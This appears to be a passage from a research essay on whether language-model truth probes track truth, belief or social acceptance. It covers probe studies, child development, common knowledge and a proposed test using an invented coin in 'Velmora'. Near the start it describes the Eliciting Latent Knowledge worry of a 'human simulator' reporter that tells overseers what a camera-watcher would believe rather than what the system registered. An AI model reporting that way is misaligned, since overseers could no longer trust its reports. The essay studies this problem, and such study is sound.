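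The model still had the information about the review. The methods picked up the most prominent yes-or-no property, and adding one sentence changed which property that was. Training on labels for the review's sentiment would have penalized a probe for matching Alice's opinion whenever she was wrong. An opinion in the prompt is also much easier to pick out than one spread across millions of training documents, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ordinary labeled probes track public opinion.

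The worry behind these experiments appeared earlier in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), where Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's owners train a "reporter", a second component that answers questions using the system's internal activations. They can check its answers only against what they see on a camera. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers based on what the system has registered about the vault. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer that a person watching the camera would believe.

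The two reporters give the same answers whenever the labelers of the training data are right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The training data cannot include correct labels for cases that fool the labelers.

The same distinction applies to institutions. Suppose the vault holds ten-crown notes, and parliament withdraws them overnight without the owner hearing of it. The direct translator should report that the notes are no longer legal tender, while a simulator of the owner would report that they still are. An individual can be wrong about an institutional fact, just as they can be wrong about the diamond. The two reporters become hard to tell apart only if the simulated people are the officials whose acceptance keeps the monetary rules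 in force.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and answer a question about someone's belief as if it were about the world. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested whether models would confirm that a user holds a belief the user has just stated. When the belief was false, models often checked whether the claim was true and rejected the user's statement that they believed it. Adding one instruction improved their accuracy, so the models could usually tell the two questions apart when the prompt made the task clear.

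### What people believed in other centuries

Researchers can vary belief while keeping truth constant by using mistaken beliefs from the past. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, June 2026) tested what happens to a model's truth reading when the model plays someone from history. The 15 personas included ten real people, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

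For each persona, they generated 120 claims that are false today but that the person would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these with 120 false claims on related topics that the person would have rejected. Their truth probe was a logistic probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, and they scaled it so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1.

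After training on 300 answers in a persona's voice, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered in character 98% of the time when asked who it was. But the truth reading for claims the persona would have believed rose by only 0.05. When a challenger said that many experts disagreed, the model maintained these claims 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true both in the persona's time and now.

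Other kinds of training raised the probe's reading further, which suggests that the small rise was not simply due to an insensitive probe. A more intensive method for giving a model a character raised the reading for the era's errors by 0.12. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model's behaviour harmful in many unrelated areas, raised the reading for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28.

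The personas had some effect on the probe. Compared with the ordinary model, all 15 personas shifted the probe's truth scores in favor of claims the historical figure would have believed over claims they would have rejected. The shift was far too small to make the probe read claims about the aether as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues also asked whether the model has a separate direction for what an era believed. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the claims each persona would have believed from those it would have rejected, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. (Two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size.)

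The near-zero cosine is less informative than it looks, because Ying and colleagues showed that two probes can have a low ordinary cosine even when they agree on nearly every statement. The truth probe's scores are better evidence. On its raw scale, claims that people of the era believed averaged −1.10, claims they rejected averaged −0.97, and claims true both then and now averaged +0.41, so past belief did not lead the probe to score false claims as true.

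It is less clear what the 95.2% accuracy means. The instructions for generating the believed claims called for superseded theories and genuine misconceptions, while those for the rejected claims also called for invented historical events. A probe might partly have learned to tell outdated theories from made-up events. Training a wording classifier like Garg's on the same claims would show how much of the accuracy comes from vocabulary.

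The study separates truth from what people used to believe and from what the model says in character, but not from modern consensus. Scientists and textbook authors now reject the aether, so a probe that tracked present-day acceptance would produce the same scores as one that tracked truth. To separate the two, researchers could keep an old model and test it on claims that experts accepted when it was trained and have since overturned.

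### Institutional claims from the past

Nineteenth-century physicists who accepted the aether were wrong even then, but Britons who accepted Victoria as their queen were right. The institutional claim "Victoria is queen" became false only when she died. Sturgeon and colleagues asked for misconceptions, so their experiment was not designed to include claims like this one, which was true when people accepted it.

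A matching test could use sentences that state the date, which would make role-play unnecessary. It would need institutional claims that were true at that date, popular errors about the institutions of the time, and brute claims that experts got wrong. For example, some people in nineteenth-century England believed that a husband could lawfully end his marriage by selling his wife at market, though the law never recognised this. The test would also need brute facts that have since changed, such as the existence of passenger pigeons, which died out in 1914. Otherwise, a difference between past and present could be mistaken for a difference between institutions and nature.

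| Statement | Popular opinion in 1882 | Expert or official opinion in 1882 | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1882, Victoria was queen of the United Kingdom | Accepted | Accepted | Yes |
| In 1882, an Englishman could lawfully end his marriage by selling his wife | Accepted by some | Rejected | No |
| In 1882, light travelled through a luminiferous aether | Most had no view | Accepted | No |
| In 1882, passenger pigeons lived wild in North America | Accepted | Accepted | Yes |

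A probe that tracks truth should score the statements about Victoria and the pigeons above those about the aether and the wife sale. If it tracks what experts and officials accepted at the time, the aether statement should score about as high as the Victoria one. If it tracks popular belief, the wife sale statement should score above a legal falsehood that nobody believed, such as the claim that an Englishman could end his marriage by changing his name.

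Vocabulary is again a problem because modern texts mention the luminiferous aether mainly to say that it does not exist. Each claim therefore needs a second sentence that uses the same words to report what people accepted. For example, "In 1882, most physicists accepted that light travelled through an aether" is true, although the claim about light is false. With "In 1882, British officials accepted Victoria as queen", both the report and the claim that she was queen are true.

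If a probe scored the two aether sentences differently and the two Victoria sentences alike, it would be separating truth from acceptance where the two differ. But a model that had memorised all four facts could produce the same pattern without representing that Victoria was queen because people accepted her as queen.

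## Whether models register that a fact depends on acceptance

An acceptance test could show whether a model has done more than memorise institutional facts, but nobody appears to have published one for a language model. The closest property researchers have measured is mutability, meaning whether the correct answer changes over time.

### Facts that change

*MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) uses 35 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Thirteen are mutable, such as "head of government". Of the 22 immutable relations, 12, such as "place of birth", usually have a single answer, and 10, such as "shares border with", can have several at once.

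The relations with several answers serve as a control. A model's training text may list both Juventus and Paris Saint-Germain as the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon's team, just as it lists both Peru and Argentina as neighbors of Chile. A probe might therefore pick out mutable facts only because they have more than one answer in the training text.

Fierro and colleagues used six models with about 7 billion parameters, all from 2023 and far less capable than current ones. They trained a linear probe on three mutable and three immutable relations, then tested it on relations left out of training. The probe was 74 to 89% accurate, depending on the model and the kind of immutable relation. A classifier given only the words of the sentence templates was 60 to 64% accurate.

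Fierro and colleagues also measured how easily the probe learned the distinction. Sending someone 6,230 labels of "mutable" or "immutable" takes 6,230 bits if the receiver can't predict any of them. If sender and receiver train the same probe as the labels arrive, each label takes only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave the correct label. The total for LLaMA was 610 bits, compared with 4,880 bits when each relation was given a random label instead, so memorising an arbitrary label for each relation would have been much harder.

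Mutable facts were also easier to override in most of the models. Fierro and colleagues chose facts that a model knew well, then wrote prompts that began "Imagine that", followed by a false answer, and asked for the fact again. Llama-2 gave the false answer for 73% of mutable facts, compared with 57% of immutable facts with one answer and 65% of those with several. Three other models showed the same pattern. LLaMA showed the opposite pattern (59% of mutable facts, against 72% and 65% of the two immutable types), which is probably not due to chance, given 177 facts of each type. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, updated mutable facts about as often as immutable ones with several answers.

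Mutable facts and institutional facts are different sets, so none of this shows that the models represent acceptance. Fierro and colleagues list capitals, citizenship and diplomatic relations as immutable, although all three depend on acceptance. Capitals can also change, as when Brazil moved its capital from Rio de Janeiro to Brasília in 1960. The mutable facts include residence, which depends mostly on where someone sleeps rather than on acceptance.

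| | Listed as immutable | Listed as mutable |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | capital, citizenship, diplomatic relations | head of government, chairperson |
| Not institutional | continent, native language | residence, work location |

The two properties overlap. By the working definition, about ten of the 13 mutable relations are institutional, compared with about seven of the 22 immutable ones. A classifier that detected institutional relations perfectly but had no information about change would match the mutability labels on 25 of the 35 relations, or 71%. So the probes may have relied partly on whether a relation is institutional.

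This is easy to check because Fierro and colleagues released their code and data. The relations they kept for testing include capitals, diplomatic relations and residence. If the probes tend to label capitals and diplomatic relations "mutable" and residence "immutable", they are detecting whether a fact is institutional more than whether it can change.

### Facts that could not be otherwise

Later work has looked for a different property: whether an event is possible. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote sets of sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with "yesterday" is inconceivable because it makes no sense. On average, language models gave the probable sentences the highest probability, followed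 by the improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones.

In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues found the same categories in activations. For each pair of categories, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the activations at the full stop. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences from other datasets at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better.

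They also used the directions to predict how many people would call an event possible. For cleaning a cloud, the prediction from one Google model was 9%, and 5% of participants said it was possible. A prediction based on the sentence's probability was 57%. For staying awake for five days, the prediction from the directions was 67%, and 53% of participants said it was possible.

In this research, an impossible event is one that breaks a law of nature, and there is no category for events that only an institution rules out. For example, a spectator at a chess match can knock over a player's king but can't resign the game for him. Researchers could write a few hundred sentences about events of this kind and measure where they fall along Lepori and colleagues' directions. If "the spectator resigned the game for the player" fell among the merely improbable events, the model might represent the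 rules of chess as a description of what people usually do.

Even if the sentence were grouped with the impossible events, the model might only have learned that spectators don't resign games. A test of whether the reading depends on the players' acceptance of the rules has to change those rules in the text before the sentence.

### What earlier sentences do to a truth reading

That kind of test needs a truth reading that responds to relevant context and ignores the rest. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Each item in one of their datasets contained a school science question, one or more relevant facts, and a proposed answer, in that order. For example, an item might contain the question of when New York has its shortest days, the facts that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there, and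 the answer June.

For Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe trained on answers without preceding facts assigned answers an average probability of 0.50 when no facts came first. The average rose to 0.78 when preceding facts supported the answer and fell to 0.24 when they contradicted it. Because the probe was trained without such facts, this is good evidence that its truth reading depends on the preceding text.

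But irrelevant text also moved the probe's reading. Schouten and colleagues replaced the facts with random characters or irrelevant facts, neither of which should have affected the reading, and compared how far it moved with how far the real facts had moved it. The ratio was 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for irrelevant facts. When they trained the probe on answers that followed relevant facts, the ratios fell to between 0.4 and 0.6 in the better layers, so irrelevant text still moved the reading about half as much as the real facts did.

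These ratios don't measure the direction of the movement. If irrelevant text raises some readings and lowers others, the changes will largely cancel when averaged over a few hundred stories. If it moves them all in the same direction, averaging won't remove the effect, and an experimenter has to subtract the effect of an irrelevant sentence.

Schouten and colleagues also labeled some of the facts "incorrect" to test whether the models relied on the label or on what they had already learned about the fact. The later layers of an instruction-tuned version of OLMo were more sensitive to the label than those of the original model. Chat models may therefore be more likely to treat what a story states as true within it. A story about an invented country avoids most of the problem, since the model has no prior information about the country's coins.

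### How children learn that some facts depend on acceptance

For more than 25 years, developmental psychologists have tested whether children understand that some facts depend on acceptance. In *Taking Decisions Seriously*, Kalish, Weissman and Bernstein (2000) asked 53 children aged three, five and seven whether pretences and conventions change what is true. The seven-year-olds consistently judged that conventions, but not pretences, change reality. The younger children often confused the two. In another experiment, three- and four-year-olds recognised that a new convention would change how people behave, but generally didn't understand how it might change the way people represent things.

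Noyes, Keil and Dunham asked a similar question about objects in a 2018 study. They told children about communities that stopped using objects such as hammers or dollar bills. Young children thought even the bills would keep working. Noyes told the Yale Daily News that children don't robustly understand the difference between the two kinds of object until they are eight or nine.

The team then moved from objects to social roles. Noyes, Keil and Dunham (2020), in *Institutional Actors*, told 90 children about an island whose people, the Vawnsies, have jobs with made-up names. One day, all the Vawnsies decide that different people hold a job. The children said whether the same action by someone who used to hold the job would still have the same result.

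Half the jobs had a result that depended on the islanders' recognition, and each was matched with a job whose result didn't. One worker kicked a ball into a tree to score a point, and another did so to knock down fruit. One gave speeches that made two islanders count as best friends, and another told jokes that made islanders laugh. The table shows how often children said the action would no longer have its result.

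| Age | Result depends on recognition | Result does not |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 32% | 28% |
| 6–7 | 41% | 16% |
| 8–9 | 77% | 8% |

The gap grows from 4 percentage points to 69. The older children said less often that a change in the community matters when asked about jokes and fruit, so they were not just more willing to say it in general. The jobs were also new to them, so they couldn't have answered from memory.

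The wording of the question made a large difference. An earlier version used other jobs and asked "can she still" do the work. Children of eight and nine said no about half the time, even for ordinary work like building and healing. Noyes and colleagues think some of the children took "can" to mean "is allowed to".

Noyes, Dunham and Keil (2022), in *Subjectivity and Social Constitution*, tested whether people share Searle's view that something can depend on acceptance without being a matter of opinion. They asked some people whether a community's decision could turn, for example, a turtle into a frog, a hammer into a screwdriver or a police officer into a judge. They asked others whether foreigners who put both members of such a pair in one category might be right.

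In all four of their studies, people judged institutional categories to depend more on the community than tools and furniture do. In three of the four, they also judged institutional categories to be less a matter of opinion. A model that became uncertain about every institutional statement as soon as someone disagreed with it would make a mistake that these people mostly avoided.

Adults disagree about whether a dollar bill is still money once people stop using dollars. Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025), in *Money on My Mind*, described to 195 adults a future "post-America" whose government has collapsed and where people trade with shells or cigarettes instead of dollars. They then showed the participants a dollar bill. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated the statement "This is money" at 3.75 on average, with 37% giving it a 6 and 28% giving it a 1. They rated "This counts as money in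 post-America" at 1.57 on average.

The split doesn't come from long familiarity with dollars, because the results for "This is" were almost the same with an invented island currency. Many people seem to classify an object by what it was made for. Language models learn from text written by such people, so a high reading for "this is money" after acceptance has ended could reflect ordinary usage. A test should name the place and the time, and use "counts as".

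Guala and colleagues also separated three things that usually go together. They described eight objects that differed in whether people originally made them as money, whether people now use them to pay, and whether local norms and the government recognise them as a mode of payment. Recognition raised the rating by 2.0 points on average, use by 1.2 and original purpose by 1.1.

### An acceptance test for language models

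The same design can be turned on a model's truth reading. The story concerns an invented country, Velmora, whose five-mark coin is made of nickel and accepted by everyone there as money. The experimenter then adds one of three sentences:

- **Neutral:** "Since the spring, nobody in Velmora, from judges to shopkeepers, has seen any snow."
- **Acceptance ends:** "Since the spring, nobody in Velmora, from judges to shopkeepers, has accepted the coin as money."
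- **False belief:** "Since the spring, nobody in Velmora, from judges to shopkeepers, has accepted the coin as nickel."

The story ends with either "In Velmora, the coin now counts as money" or "In Velmora, the coin now consists of nickel", and the experimenter takes the truth reading at the full stop. As with matched pairs of statements about banknotes, nearly everything except the kind of fact stays the same. The money statement should become false once people stop accepting the coin, but the nickel statement should stay true despite the false belief. The story mentions no law, so the model can't get the answer from the rule that a parliament can withdraw a coin.

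Let m₀ be the reading for the money statement after the neutral sentence, and m₁ the reading after acceptance ends. Let n₀ be the reading for the nickel statement after the neutral sentence, and n₁ the reading after the false belief spreads. The result of the test is a difference in differences:

D = (m₁ − m₀) − (n₁ − n₀)

The numbers below are invented. On this scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

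| Imaginary model | m₀ | m₁ | n₀ | n₁ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to acceptance | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.70 | −0.47 |
| Follows the latest sentence | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Ignores the story | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

In the top row, the money reading falls by 0.65 and the nickel reading by 0.18, so D = −0.65 + 0.18 = −0.47. The nickel reading should not fall, but some movement is likely given what Schouten and colleagues found. In the middle row, the money and nickel readings both fall by 0.60, so that model only lowers the reading for whatever the last sentence says people reject.

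A single story is weak evidence, so the experimenter should average D over many. If D varied between stories with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average would have a standard error of 0.4/√4 = 0.2 over four stories and 0.04 over 100. The experimenter should also use the probe's raw scores instead of probabilities, because the function σ flattens out near 0 and 1. A one-point drop in the raw score lowers a probability of 0.98 to 0.95, but lowers one of 0.73 to 0.50. Two statements that start at different levels could therefore seem to respond differently even if their raw scores change by the same amount.

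The probe's training set should include short stories, because probes in Schouten and colleagues' experiments were steadier when the training examples had relevant text before them. But it should leave out stories in which people start or stop accepting something, since otherwise the probe could learn the answer from the training labels.

### Other explanations for a pass

A model could get a large negative D without registering that money depends on acceptance. Its nickel reading might stay the same in every story, or it might have learned only to associate the phrase "nobody accepts" with claims about money being false. More versions of the story can test these explanations.

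| What the story adds | Reading for the coin's status | Reading for "consists of nickel" |
|---|---|---|
| The mint melts down every coin and recasts it in steel, and people go on accepting it | Same | Falls |
| Most shoppers wrongly think that a new law has withdrawn the coin, but courts, banks and tax offices still accept it | Same | Same |
| In a play popular in Velmora, nobody accepts the coin | Same | Same |
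| People in a neighbouring country think that the coin is worthless | Same | Same |

The recast coin is used to test whether the nickel reading can fall when it should. A model that passed the main test only because its readings for metals never change would fail this test.

To test the mistake about the law, the statement about status should be "In Velmora, the coin is legal tender", because a coin that shoppers refuse may no longer count as money. As with common-law marriage, the popular error doesn't change the law, so the reading should stay high. If it falls, the model is probably tracking what most people in the story think rather than the acceptance that legal status depends on.

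The case of the play tests whether the model distinguishes pretending that something has changed from agreeing that it has, a distinction that the younger children in Kalish and colleagues' study often missed. The case of the neighbouring country tests whether any disagreement at all lowers the model's confidence in an institutional fact.

Familiar phrases are harder to rule out, because "no longer accepted" is common in text about old coins. The remedy is to invent the institution too, as Noyes and colleagues did with children. A story could describe an island where a person the others recognise as a "cauter" decides how to punish rule-breakers. The islanders then stop recognising Ana as a cauter. "Ana's decision now settles the punishment" should become false, while "Ana can now lift a heavy basket" should stay true. A model that passes with many invented roles has probably learned something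 general about recognition.

Related results suggest that the money reading would fall. Truth readings respond to relevant facts even in a small model from 2023, and "nobody accepts the coin as money" is highly relevant. The nickel reading is much less certain to stay the same. In the role-play experiment with historical figures, the truth reading for an era's mistaken beliefs barely rose. That is some evidence that the nickel reading would hold, but the model had already learned that those beliefs were false. Its only information about Velmora comes from the story, so it could reasonably treat a whole country's change of belief as evidence about the metal. The story may need to give the cause of the false belief, such as a forged laboratory report.

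Asking a chatbot whether the coin is still money and still nickel can't replace this test. Current chatbots would very likely answer correctly, but they can work that out while writing a reply, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the truth reading at the full stop had already changed.

### Changing the activations

All these versions change the text, so they don't show how the model gets from the sentence about acceptance to the reading for the coin. Schouten and colleagues have tried a suitable method on Llama-2-13B. While the model processed a fact marked as correct, they pushed its activations toward "false" along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14. Answers that the fact supported became less probable, while answers that it contradicted became more probable. The largest change was about 10 percentage points, so a fact's position along this direction has some influence on what follows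 but is clearly not the only influence.

For the coin, the experimenter would leave the story unchanged and push the activations for "nobody has accepted the coin as money" toward "false". If the model's reading for the coin depends on whether it represents that sentence as true, the reading for "counts as money" should recover somewhat, and the reading for "consists of nickel" should hardly change. A push of the same size in a random direction should not produce this recovery.

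A null result would be hard to interpret, because the model might represent acceptance along another direction. The experimenter could then replace all the activations at that sentence with those from a copy of the story in which everyone still accepts the coin. If that didn't restore the reading either, the information may have reached the activations at later words before the swap, so the experimenter should repeat the swap from the earliest layers. If swapping the activations at the sentence about snow restored the reading just as well, the effect would not depend on acceptance.

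## Tracking beliefs about other people's beliefs

The story of the coin in Velmora describes the coin as "accepted by everyone there as money". Philosophers disagree about what this acceptance requires. It may be enough for each person to treat the coin as money, or each may also have to expect the others to accept it, expect the others to expect that, and so on. If the second view is right, a model that fully represented why the coin is money would have to track beliefs about beliefs, and current models still make many mistakes with those.

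### Whether acceptance needs nested beliefs

Suppose every student in a class knows the instructor will be late, but each thinks nobody else knows. If one of them announces that the instructor will be late, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows, everyone knows *that*, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) uses this example to distinguish mutual knowledge, which the students had from the start, from common knowledge, which the announcement created.

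To define the two, let Kᵢ(A) be the set of possible situations in which person i knows A. ⋂ᵢ means that a condition holds for every person i in the group.

K¹(A) = ⋂ᵢ Kᵢ(A)

Kᵐ(A) = ⋂ᵢ Kᵢ(Kᵐ⁻¹(A))

K*(A) = K¹(A) ∩ K²(A) ∩ K³(A) ∩ …

K¹ is mutual knowledge and K* is common knowledge. The layers grow quickly, and in a group of three, K³ alone covers 27 chains of the form "Ann knows that Ben knows that Cara knows".

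In David Lewis's account of convention, drivers keep to the right because the others do, and the conditions that make this a convention must be common knowledge as well as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out these conditions. Everyone must keep to the right, expect the others to, and have roughly the same preferences about who drives where. If all but one driver keep to the right, everyone must want the last one to do so too. There must also be an alternative, such as keeping to the left, that everyone would want the last driver to follow if all the others did. Ann has reason to keep right only if she expects Ben to, and Ben has reason to only if he expects Ann to, so Ann's decision depends partly on what she thinks Ben expects of her.

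Nobody can think infinitely many thoughts one after another, and Lewis didn't believe that anyone had to. He required only that people have *reason* to believe each layer, and he gave a finite set of conditions that supplies all the reasons. Suppose a crier in Velmora's main square announces, with everyone listening, that all the shops will take the new coin. Call the announcement A* and the fact about the shops E. Lewis's conditions are then:

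1. Everyone knows that A* happened.
2. Anyone who knows that A* happened can infer that everyone knows it.
3. Anyone who knows that A* happened can infer E.

People must also reason the same way about A* and know that they do. Ann infers E from the announcement. She also infers that Ben heard it and that he knows E too, because he reasons as she does. Ben can make the same inference about Cara, and Ann knows that he can, so Ann knows that Ben knows that Cara knows E. Repeating this inference gives every further layer.

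People may be able to follow a convention without knowing that an alternative is possible. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, on religious grounds, that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their words still have their meanings by convention. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticised the requirement that a convention be common knowledge.

Searle denied that a shared attitude can be built out of individual ones. He imagined business school graduates who each pursue their own profit because they believe this will benefit humanity, and who believe their classmates are doing the same. Each has the right intention and the right beliefs about the others, but they are not acting together unless they have made a pact. If Searle is right, accepting a coin as money could consist of many people each thinking "we accept this", with no thoughts about each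 other's thoughts.

The graduates example shows that stacked beliefs are not enough for a shared intention, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Better evidence for that comes from very young children, who cooperate before they understand other minds. Stephen Butterfill has used this fact against another attempt to build shared action out of individual intentions.

What people know openly differs from what each of them merely knows. Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, discusses a case in which students win money if they all write down the same US state without consulting each other. If their professor tells the whole class that she grew up in Maine, they will probably all write "Maine". If she whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, they probably won't. She could also whisper to each student that she has told everyone, but that only this student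 knows she has. Everyone would then know that everyone knows, but the fact still wouldn't be public. Further whispers can add more layers of knowledge about what others know without making the fact public.

Lederman considers an explanation that avoids infinite lists of beliefs, on which a fact p is public in a group if some situation E holds that entails both p and that everyone knows E. Two diners who hear a loud quarrel at the next table are in such a situation, because each can hear the quarrel and see the other hearing it. Lederman also doubts that having infinitely many beliefs is a problem. For every number n above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly n times, and he holds all these beliefs without effort.

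Most plausibly, acceptance usually requires some public fact from which people could work out the layers of belief about each other's beliefs, but they seldom need to do so. A model could then represent why Velmora's coin is money by representing that everyone openly takes it as payment. It would need to represent nested beliefs only where people's private views differ from their public behaviour.

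### How a model looks up one character's belief

In the simplest case, which has no nested beliefs, a model reads a story about what two people do and answers a question about what one of them believes. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out in unusual detail how a model does this, mainly by studying Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

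In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink. The model then uses these labels in an operation that they call a lookback. It puts one copy of a label next to information that may be needed later and another copy where that information is needed. Attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier tokens, matches the two copies and retrieves the information next to the first.

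Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks. In the binding lookback, the labels for "second character" and "second object" lead to the label "second drink". In the answer lookback, "second drink" leads to the word "coffee".

The evidence comes from patching, which means running the model on two stories and copying activations from one run into the other. In one experiment, the correct answer to the original story was "coffee", the drink mentioned second. The other story introduced the characters and objects in the opposite order and used new drinks, so its answer, "tea", was the drink mentioned first. Prakash and colleagues took the activation at the final colon, where the model is about to answer, and copied it from the other story's run into the original's. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and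 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the wrong answer for both stories. This is hard to explain unless the activation at those layers carried the label "first drink", which the model then used to look up the drink in the original story.

The table lists this experiment and the others with the layers at which patching worked.

| Activations copied | Layers | Change in the answer |
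|---|---|---|
| Characters and objects, with the drinks' activations held fixed | 20–34 | To the other drink in the story |
| Drinks | 33–38 | To the other drink in the story |
| Final colon | 34–52 | To the drink in the position that was correct in the other story |
| Final colon | After 56 | To the other story's drink |
| Sentence about who can see whom | 10–23 | From "unknown" to the drink |
| Question and answer prompt | After 31 | From "unknown" to the drink |

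In the last two rows, the stories include an added sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob should know about the coffee. Between layers 24 and 31, copying the activations for only that sentence or only the question had no effect. Copying both worked at every layer from 10 on. Prakash and colleagues infer a third lookback, the visibility lookback, whose two label copies have to match. They could not establish exactly what it fetches, but their results are consistent with it fetching the label of the person being observed.

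They ran each experiment on 80 two-character stories and used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly. The results therefore describe how the model succeeds on a simple task and don't show how it fails on harder ones. However, they found signs of the same mechanism in two other models and a second set of stories.

Lookbacks matter for the acceptance test because they suggest that a model may store who believes what and combine the pieces only when processing a later word requires it. After reading that shopkeepers have stopped accepting a coin, the model could store that information at the words that report it. The truth reading for "the coin counts as money" would then fall only if processing that statement triggered the right lookup. A failed test might mean that the lookup didn't happen, even though the model had stored the information.

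In earlier work from 2024, Zhu and colleagues reported that linear probes could read both a model's own beliefs and those of story characters from the model's activations. Changing those activations had a large effect on how well the model answered questions about beliefs. This is evidence that a model can separate what a character believes from what is true in the story. But as Prakash and colleagues point out, it doesn't explain how the model arrives at either.

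### When the believer is the user

Some failures on questions about belief have little to do with tracking what people believe. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about fact, belief and knowledge. Models averaged 80.7% accuracy on false beliefs attributed to a third person ("Mary believes that…"), but only 54.4% on false beliefs that the user had stated in the first person ("I believe that…").

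The group published results for 24 models in November 2025. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. For third-person beliefs, the drop was 1.6% in the newer models and 15.5% in the older ones.

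A model that handles Mary's false belief almost as well as her true one can evidently separate belief from fact. When the false belief was the user's own, the models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. Adding one instruction was later found to improve the answers, which also suggests that the errors come from this tendency rather than from an inability to separate belief from fact. KaBLE is therefore better evidence about how developers have trained chatbots to treat users than about whether models can represent a belief.

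KaBLE also has questions that nest one person's knowledge inside another's, and these are easier than they look. If James knows that Mary knows that p, then Mary knows that p, because nobody can know something false. For the same reason, p is true:

K_James(K_Mary(p)) ⊆ K_Mary(p) ⊆ p

A reader can therefore infer p from the chain without considering what James or Mary has seen. Chains of "believes" don't allow this inference, but many are easy for another reason.

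### Counting the events behind a nested question

The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" contains four layers of belief. But if all four people watched together as someone put the cake in a cupboard, a reader can ignore the names and still correctly answer "the cupboard". *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that researchers have mistakenly measured the depth of the wording instead of the depth of the problem.

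Their alternative is the effective order of a question. Take the chain of people q₁, …, q_k in the question and cut it off after the first person, the second and so on. For each shortened chain, find the latest event in the story that settles what those people believe, and call it s_j. The effective order is the number of different events:

r = |{s₁, s₂, …, s_k}| ≤ k

An invented story shows how this works. On a small island, the harbourmaster decides what passengers pay the ferry fare in.

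- On Monday, he tells Ann, Ben and Cara together that the fare is payable in shells.
- On Tuesday, while Cara is away, he tells Ann and Ben together that it is now payable in beads.
- On Wednesday, he tells Ann alone that it is now payable in coins.

| Question | Event that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does Ann think the fare is payable in? | Wednesday | Coins |
| What does Ann think Ben thinks? | Tuesday | Beads |
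| What does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks? | Monday | Shells |

Three events settle the three layers, so the last question has an effective order of 3. If the harbourmaster had told all three about the coins on Wednesday, that one event would have settled every layer. The answer to each question would be "coins", and the last question, with the same wording, would have an effective order of 1.

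When You and colleagues applied this measure to the hardest questions in three existing benchmarks, they found that most were shallower than labeled.

| Benchmark | Layers in the question | Average effective order | Questions with a separate event for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

For Hi-ToM, 2.5% is 3 questions out of 120. In 85% of its fourth-order questions, the correct answer was also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter question. Of the layers that collapsed, 54% did so because the added person had seen the same event as someone already in the chain. In another 33%, people had seen different events, but the events only some of them saw had not moved the object. In the remaining 13%, a sentence reported several layers at once.

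The audit also weakens the claim by Street and colleagues that language models match adults on higher-order tasks. Their benchmark has statements at levels up to six, but none has an effective order above three.

In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) trained small networks from scratch only on first-order questions about where people think objects are. The networks then answered 56 to 79% of second-order questions and 46 to 69% of third-order questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible locations. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can progress to nested beliefs without first acquiring other advanced skills. But a network that ignored one of the names in a question would also beat guessing whenever the shorter question had the same answer, as it does in many of Hi-ToM's questions. Similar scores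 on questions where the two answers differ would be stronger evidence that the networks track nested beliefs.

### What models and people scored

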